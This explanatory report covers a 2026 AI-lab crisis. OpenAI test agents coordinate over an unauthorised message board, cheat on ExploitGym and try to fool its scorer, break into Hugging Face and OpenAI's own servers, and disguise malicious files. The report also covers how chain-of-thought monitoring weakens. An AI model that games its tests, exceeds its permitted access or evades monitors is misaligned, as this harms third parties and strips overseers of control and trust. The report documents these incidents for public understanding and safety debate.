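# The AI lab crisis of September 2026: agent break-ins, resignations and calls to slow down

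## What happened in the ten days, and what one needs to know to follow it

In September 2026 the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems faced doubts, some from their own staff, about whether they could control what they were building. People in the industry call these companies frontier labs, using "frontier" to mean the most advanced models of the day. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched a model that it admitted was harder to monitor. A researcher at its rival Anthropic publicly resigned. Break-ins by AI systems became public, most of which had happened months earlier. The heads of companies that had competed for years said within hours of each other that development should slow down.

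*Ten days that changed the course of AI* (Bensinger and Seetharaman, 2026), published by the news agency Reuters on 19 September, covered these events in one story and opened with four developments. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had quit, warning that the pace of AI development threatens human existence, possibly within a decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, had put the odds of human extinction above 10%. AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by themselves, had reportedly colluded in large numbers and breached computer systems. The heads of five rival companies had called for slower development. Reuters also relayed a comparison with the invention of the atomic bomb.

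The four differ a good deal as evidence. Coxon's warning is the judgement of an insider who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he thought both cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate for the next ten years. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes it together with an admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for the problem. The break-ins, by contrast, left traces in other people's systems. Outside researchers linked hundreds of suspicious software packages to OpenAI's agents, a finding discussed in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic itself revealed a fourth case of its model entering outside systems without permission, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet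 Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026). The company heads mostly offered short posts on social media, apart from one long essay. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) counted nine hours from the first statement to the last and remarked that it remained to be seen whether they agreed on what "slow" means.

Reuters wrote of "a 10-day stretch". Its account implies 3 to 12 September, from the press conference at which OpenAI presented its new model, GPT-6 Astra (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*), to the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. These boundaries are approximate, because related events continued after 12 September. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, gave his support only on 13 September, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026, *微软开始强调“人类控制权”*).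 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

At least one call for a slowdown came before Coxon's resignation on 8 September, which Reuters treats as the turning point. *AI's existential crisis explodes but AI companies plunge ahead anyway* (Hof, 2026) links to a report of 7 September in which OpenAI's chief scientist was already arguing for slower research. The attacks also came before the ten days, when most of the events were disclosures and reactions.

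| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra and admits that it is harder to monitor | Fried |
| By 4 September | Outside researchers report an attack by AI agents on disused wikis | Willison |
| By 7 September | OpenAI's chief scientist argues for slowing AI research | Hof |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Huamani |
| 9 September | Evan Hubinger puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% | Stanciuc |
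| By 10 September | Anthropic reveals a fourth case of unauthorised access by its model | Muncaster |
| By 11 September | OpenAI's chief executive reportedly tells staff that the company may slow its leading-edge work | Hof |
| By 12 September | Researchers link OpenAI's agents to an attack in May on RubyGems, a store of software packages | Willison |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier"; three rivals agree the same day | Berkowitz |
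| 13 September | Microsoft's Satya Nadella backs "deliberate pacing" | Huxiu (虎嗅网) |
| 16 September | OpenAI discloses six more incidents | Fried and Sabin |
| 19 September | Reuters publishes its account of the ten days | Bensinger and Seetharaman |

### The companies and their share offerings

Anthropic and OpenAI are each other's chief rivals. Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic quit OpenAI to start the company in 2021, and Anthropic has long presented itself as the more safety-minded of the two. At OpenAI, Sam Altman is chief executive, Greg Brockman is president and Jakub Pachocki is chief scientist.

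Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Demis Hassabis, a Nobel laureate, co-founded it and is now its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, so Reuters' description of the five as chief executives is slightly inaccurate for him. Elon Musk heads SpaceXAI, which was a separate company named xAI until it became part of the rocket company SpaceX in February 2026; Reuters and others still use the old name. The fifth company, Microsoft, holds a large stake in OpenAI and also builds its own models under Mustafa Suleyman. He told Fortune in an interview that now was the time for the top labs to coordinate on safety (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*).

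The people involved form a small circle. Suleyman founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Shane Legg in London in 2010, and Musk was among its early investors, according to the timeline in R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026). Musk later co-founded OpenAI. Several of these companies were founded in response to one of the others, by people who did not trust somebody else to build the technology.

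They also compete with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, and the Trump administration wants the United States to win that race. A lab that slows down alone may therefore lose its lead to a competitor.

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Reuters reported that the offerings could value them at well above $1 trillion. In the spring, Anthropic had reached its end-of-2026 target of $30 billion in annualised revenue eight months early, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), while OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had privately questioned whether her company could pay for its future computing contracts unless revenue grew faster.

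On 12 September Fortune released an interview in which Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic had filed for its own offering by 30 October. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in the first half of the year Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion, more than fourteen times the figure for the same months of 2025, and a net loss of $80.7 billion. A company with such accounts has to persuade investors that it will keep growing fast, and its growth depends heavily on better models, so keeping a promise to slow down is expensive.

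### The terms of the dispute

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by itself over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In OpenAI's demonstration video, Astra formatted a legal contract, searched for food, booked a tennis court and built a 3D game. It opened the programs and did these tasks itself, whereas a chatbot would have explained how to do them.

A swarm is a group of many agents that work at once and can pass messages or build on each other's work. In May 2026, one seems to have attacked RubyGems, where programmers download code packages for the Ruby language. The RubyGems security team had to stop new sign-ups and deal with hundreds of malicious packages. Researchers who later examined the packages noticed that many had "oai" in a name or address field, that AI appeared to have written the code, and that the agents used the same tricks to fetch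 files as a group of agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged as its own. Willison finds the last point the most convincing. OpenAI was looking into the researchers' report by 15 September (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*).

The RubyGems case also helps to explain alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Many of the packages collected public documents from British government websites, presumably because someone had given the agents a research task. Some packages also tried to steal access keys. If the task was only to gather documents, the agents that went after the keys were misaligned, because they pursued a person's goal by means that person would not have allowed. Misalignment in this sense does not require malice.

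Brockman ended the Astra briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's charter, quoted by Franzen (2026) in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. A system that did the work of a good accountant or programmer would not qualify, but one that outdid every research institute in the world at the institute's own subject might. Coxon had something of this kind in mind when warning of systems that could "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight".

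Many researchers expect AI to get there through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, so that each generation helps produce the next one sooner. OpenAI said that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. Anthropic said in mid-September that AI now "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*). Some people use the term only for the complete loop, in which models develop better versions of themselves on their own. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) uses it in that sense. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has described a loop without people in it. But the worry about alignment grows as AI does more of the work, because people have less time to find a fault in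 one system before that system helps build the next.

Pacing, the word in the title of Amodei's essay, means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) quotes a passage that gives the purpose: "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Amodei expected progress to still seem fast. A pause stops some or all of the work for a time. A lab that trains a stronger model every four months would be pacing if it moved to one every eight months, and pausing if it trained nothing for half a year. Pauses can be narrow. After the break-ins that became public in the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their evaluations, the tests in which their agents had escaped, while they added monitoring and safeguards.

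A pause is also easier to verify than pacing. Anyone with access to the computers can see whether a training run has stopped, but to judge whether a company is pacing, you have to know how fast it would otherwise have gone.

### Earlier warnings, 2023 and 2024

There had been earlier calls to stop or slow down. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. (Berkowitz's statement that Musk had stayed out of previous industry-wide calls for a slowdown can therefore only be true of later ones.) No leading lab stopped. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical nuance, and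 Musk announced xAI that July. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed. The statement didn't commit them to any specific action, which probably made it easier to sign. In November 2023 Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged in a non-binding declaration that AI could do catastrophic harm.

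The resignations from OpenAI had more definite results, though mostly inside the company. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike left within days of each other. They had led the "superalignment" team, which OpenAI had set up the year before to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and to which it had promised a fifth of its computing power. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team; Leike went to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left in April after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he risked losing valuable shares. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them, so later leavers could speak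 more freely. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, also left, writing that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, and OpenAI disbanded his team.

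## July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

The warnings of 2023 and 2024 mostly concerned systems that did not exist yet. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers without being told to. Researchers and businesses use Hugging Face's platform to share AI models and datasets. The attack is unusually well documented because both companies published accounts and outside investigators studied what the agents wrote as they worked.

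### The test and the attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve hidden data called the "flag". The instructions prohibited getting the flag any other way. OpenAI wanted to see the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products and gave some agents budgets large enough to run for days. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without direct internet access. OpenAI meant them to have no contact with one another.

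Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30 to 40% of the programs, the flaw can't be used to reach the flag. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the attack were among those 198.

On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help on OpenAI's internal systems, where other agents could see it. Within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched had used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’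 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and investigates incidents, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

On 10 July an agent posted Hugging Face users' working credentials on the board. Early on 11 July agents extracted internal data from the company's servers, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, and in under 13 hours went from a foothold on one of them to administrator-level access across several clusters. They took passwords and keys for databases, cloud services and the company's internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but the change never reached the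 live service.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR ranked as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why but suspects an outside process shut them down. The rest carried on until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

The harm to Hugging Face's customers was limited. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but it had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) cites a later company statement that the agents had reached five customer datasets. The agents had also taken over an application run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal and used it as a base for the attack. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said in Axios' *Scoop*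 (2026) that Modal's own platform "was not compromised in any way".

### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July, partly with AI tools that sort its security alerts. It disclosed the break-in publicly on 16 July and also reported it to the police, but did not yet know whose agents were responsible. Its staff first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run.

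OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any of its data. It connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The activity the team had discovered took place later, on OpenAI's own computers. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days, and Hugging Face had stopped it itself.

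OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. Agents had been leaving each other notes on its systems since 12 May, during training. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and some internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were communicating in the same way, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Heavy traffic from the agents crashed a shared internal service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the service, inadvertently wiping the agents' messages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders who handled the crash did not realise that the agents were working together, although some of their colleagues had noticed.

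### 19 July: OpenAI's own research computers

OpenAI found out what had happened through an alert from a separate incident. On 19 July agents in two test runs broke into the company's research infrastructure. In one run they took control of the machine running their sandbox. In the other, agents built on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. The agents gained control of a research cluster and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. They also created network connections that may have opened a small part of OpenAI's internal systems to traffic from the internet.

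The first alert came at 12:03 UTC, according to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report. Agents were reading the secrets by 14:43, and they gained their deepest access at about 16:00. Responders began to stop the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert, so most of the damage happened while OpenAI was already investigating. Three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent solved its assigned task in the intended way. Over the following hours, staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI says that neither customer data nor its products were affected.

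The second model belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI released in September, but its later training was different. On 28 July OpenAI had said publicly that no model planned for release took part in exploiting Hugging Face. This was accurate, but it did not cover what the second model had done on OpenAI's own machines.

### What METR could and could not examine

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back when they pointed out gaps in the data. They received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes to itself while it works. METR's statements about what agents believed or wanted are based on that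 text. The three also talked to nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The records were nearly complete for the days they covered. METR traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and estimated that its transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's traffic. But OpenAI set the period, which ended on 13 July, so METR saw nothing of the break-in on 19 July and almost nothing from before 7 July. The investigators could not question the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how OpenAI ran its own inquiry. The Decoder reported that METR had proposed in late July that investigations of this kind should also look for the causes in training,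 which could take weeks or months.

OpenAI could also cut anything not yet public. METR says that, except where it states otherwise, the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its findings.

The weakest point of the investigation is that the three investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, because a single transcript could run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Sol was one of the two models in the attack and ran about 5% of the agents. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and once failed to make clear that a plainly deceptive act was one. The investigators noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have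 caught them. The message counts are therefore much more reliable than the findings about motive.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI's first statement said that the models had been trying to steal the test's solutions, but METR found a different motive. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task. However, they had concluded from a published paper about the test that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped that records of other test runs at Hugging Face would show how it worked.

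METR had Sol classify the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
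| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. The first two reasons also overlap, since an agent might look for old records to study the scorer. When Sol had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. In August, OpenAI still described looking up solutions as a primary driver, so the two accounts differ in emphasis.

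The scorer that the agents expected did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the one they already had, and breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

### Did the agents collude?

Reuters wrote in September that agents had reportedly colluded in large numbers, and much of the record fits that description. The agents used a channel that OpenAI had not approved. They divided up the work, assigned owners to parts of it and let each other veto risky steps. Their common aim was to cheat. They usually knew that the attack was not allowed, but of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined anyway. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

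Several experiments could help the group only if an agent risked crashing itself or failing its own task, and some agents took that risk. One volunteer tried to force its own container to reset and never reported back. Its transcript ends just after the attempt. Another, with a very large budget left, hesitated until others urged it on, and then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

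That last remark also suggests a less dramatic explanation. Most of the agents recruited for these experiments thought they had little to lose, because they had nearly used up their budgets or assumed that the scorer would fail them for having already seen the flag by cheating. An agent that still had a good chance of success could act differently. The one that first proposed a way of spying on the scorer removed its own device minutes before finishing, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

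About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single model, which also explains much of their apparent unity. Copies in the same situation tend to have the same idea without having to agree on it. For example, two agents seem to have independently invented personal mailboxes on the board, five hours apart. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and it later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels. The agents may have joined the group and helped it simply because the model had learned to do so.

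The agents also deferred to each other too easily. One hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first took as permission. The group was not very disciplined either. Agents overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to pause and once impersonated one another by accident.

METR found little sign of hostility to people. The agents wrote constantly about getting past automatic checks but very rarely about deceiving humans. In the clearest cases of such deception, they gave malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions. A few agents refused to take part. One vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this manipulative, although the group was using a hijacked application to do its work. Sol found between three and six agents in all the transcripts that considered raising the alarm,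 and none that did, which makes it harder to believe that the agents had good intentions towards people. Some thought that reporting was not their task, while others saw no way to reach a human and did not look for one.

"Collusion" accurately describes what the agents did to the test and to Hugging Face, whose servers they broke into for the sake of a test score. The word is misleading if it suggests a plot against humanity, for which METR found no evidence.

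### OpenAI's "warning shot"

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It named four patterns in the models' behaviour: cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. It also blamed its own precautions, because the test lacked both the safeguards in its products and the monitoring of models' chains of thought that it uses in much of its other work. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but this claim is weakened by hindsight, since OpenAI already knew what to look for.

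In a blog post on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report it published the same day, OpenAI wrote "could have" in the same sentence and described the attack as an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events. The combination may have been rare, but the underlying behaviour was not confined to that week, because agents had been building message boards since May and those of 19 July belonged partly to another model. Amodei based a forecast on the attack in his September essay, and by then more break-ins had become public.

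### California's suit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees, in San Francisco Superior Court. The state accuses them of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a whole community shares. It argues that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. The state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

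OpenAI's own chronology gives that argument some support. There were alerts in May and June, and on 26 May, according to its technical report, agents in an unrelated training run used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no link between that episode and the July attack. In its defence, OpenAI can point out that the agents relied on previously unknown software flaws, although a company that tests its models' hacking skills has reason to expect them to find such flaws.

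In the complaint, the state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, though it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. It says the company responded with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). No court has yet tested these claims.

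California is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, any profits from those practices, and up to $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the fines could reach $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A count based on misled customers could be far higher. The orders are probably the more serious threat, though, because they could give a court a say in how OpenAI tests its models.

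OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said it would keep working constructively with the attorney general (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Other labs, including Anthropic, have had similar incidents, but that does not answer the charge that OpenAI told the public about only a third of its own.

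## From the staff letter of July to the launch of Astra on 3 September

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the frontier labs published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and regulatory means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to slow down to exist in case the world needed it later, but were not asking anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

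The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day and more than 1,300 by 9 September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). A copy of the list saved on the first evening by akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from elsewhere. Of all the signatories, 267 withheld their names. The blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) quotes an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that almost 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, against about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google's AI operations. The post also notes that SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing.

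Many signatories ran the research that they wanted to be able to slow. Amodei and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, signed. So did Pachocki; Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who also signed, lists the head of Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, among the signatories. Coxon and Hubinger, whose warnings made the news in September, appear further down the list.

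OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, while Meta declined to comment, according to ABC7 New York's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

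People with quite different views signed the letter. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared AI that creates better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Dylan Moore, who works on robotics there, supported having the tools but did not want the United States to lose its edge by slowing down while competitors advanced.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter's wording was too soft. Soares objected to the opening sentence, which says that a better future is "not guaranteed". Soares wrote that experts disagree over whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. A blunter letter would have been clearer about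 the danger but would have lost signatories such as Moore.

### Why no company wants to slow down alone

The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two equally matched companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or carry on. The numbers below are illustrative, and a higher number means a better outcome for that company.

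| | B slows down | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| A carries on | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

A does better by carrying on, whatever B does. If B slows down, A takes the lead by carrying on and gets 4 instead of 3. If B carries on too, A avoids falling behind and gets 2 instead of 1. The same reasoning applies to B, so both carry on and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing down together. A government could change this with a penalty. If the penalty took 2 points from any company that carried on, each company would do better by slowing down, whatever the other did.

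Some companies may have other preferences. In June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. If that is true, Anthropic would rather slow down with its rivals than win alone, so its 3 and 4 swap places. It would then need only proof that its rivals had slowed down, not the threat of a penalty.

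Such proof is hard to get. Anthropic pointed out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic thought one lab could pause immediately on its own, but that this would mostly change which company was in front.

### The training pauses of July and August

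Both companies stopped some of their work that summer. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had broken into its research computers, OpenAI shut down the service that runs code for models in training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the two-week pause as the first time OpenAI had paused part of its AI development over safety.

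OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, after it had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and tests continued, as did other research and product work. OpenAI also introduced a stricter rule. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

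OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) later gave figures on how the company's allocation of computing power had changed. The July restrictions sharply reduced the computing power used for reinforcement learning. A second set of restrictions had much less effect. On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy, and restricted the model to more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the loss, so the total hardly changed.

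Researchers had apparently found other uses for the idle chips. A pacing agreement that covers only one model can therefore leave a company doing almost as much training as before. To slow the whole company, a regulator would probably have to limit its total computing power, or at least monitor how it uses its chips.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic said it did not need a pause like OpenAI's, because its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its internal ones too, after learning that its Claude models had entered real computer systems during tests. It had also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings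 in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. Anthropic dated these changes to the past month, so some of the pauses were probably already under way when it said it did not need one. By the end of August the tests and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for review. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

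Anthropic had made a longer intervention in April, when it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were building them faster than they could check them. More than 10% of the environments had problems, such as tasks that a model could not solve or could pass by cheating. To test the effect of such flaws, the company then trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating and put it in a simulation based partly on the Hugging Face attack. The model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' simulated systems, whereas before this training it had behaved far less badly. This is decent evidence that repairing training environments makes models safer, although Anthropic does not think cheating is the only cause of misalignment.

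### The launch of Astra

The ten days began on 3 September, when OpenAI launched Astra at a press briefing. The company had trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips in Texas, in its largest training run so far. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar situations, Astra scored 66% with the standard software and 99.9% with a more elaborate set of tools. OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%.

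Brockman's remarks about AGI were more cautious than the line "Welcome to the AGI era" suggests. Fried reports that he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports him saying that AGI had come in bits and pieces, rather than in the single big moment he had once predicted. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a New Stack report quoted by Spyglass. Test scores and a staged demonstration can't establish that Astra meets the stricter standard in OpenAI's charter.

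OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought to monitor its behaviour, and Pachocki told reporters that the company would have to strengthen this method or combine it with others, such as inspecting activity inside the network. Three days later, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gave three reasons why the method was getting weaker. Models now mix their private reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers have to supervise, so training can influence the reasoning as well. Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down.

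Fortune (2026) reported that Astra used looped transformers, a design in which data passes through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so that the model can do more work before it writes anything. Outside experts also feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning, though they did not necessarily think Astra itself was harder to monitor. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

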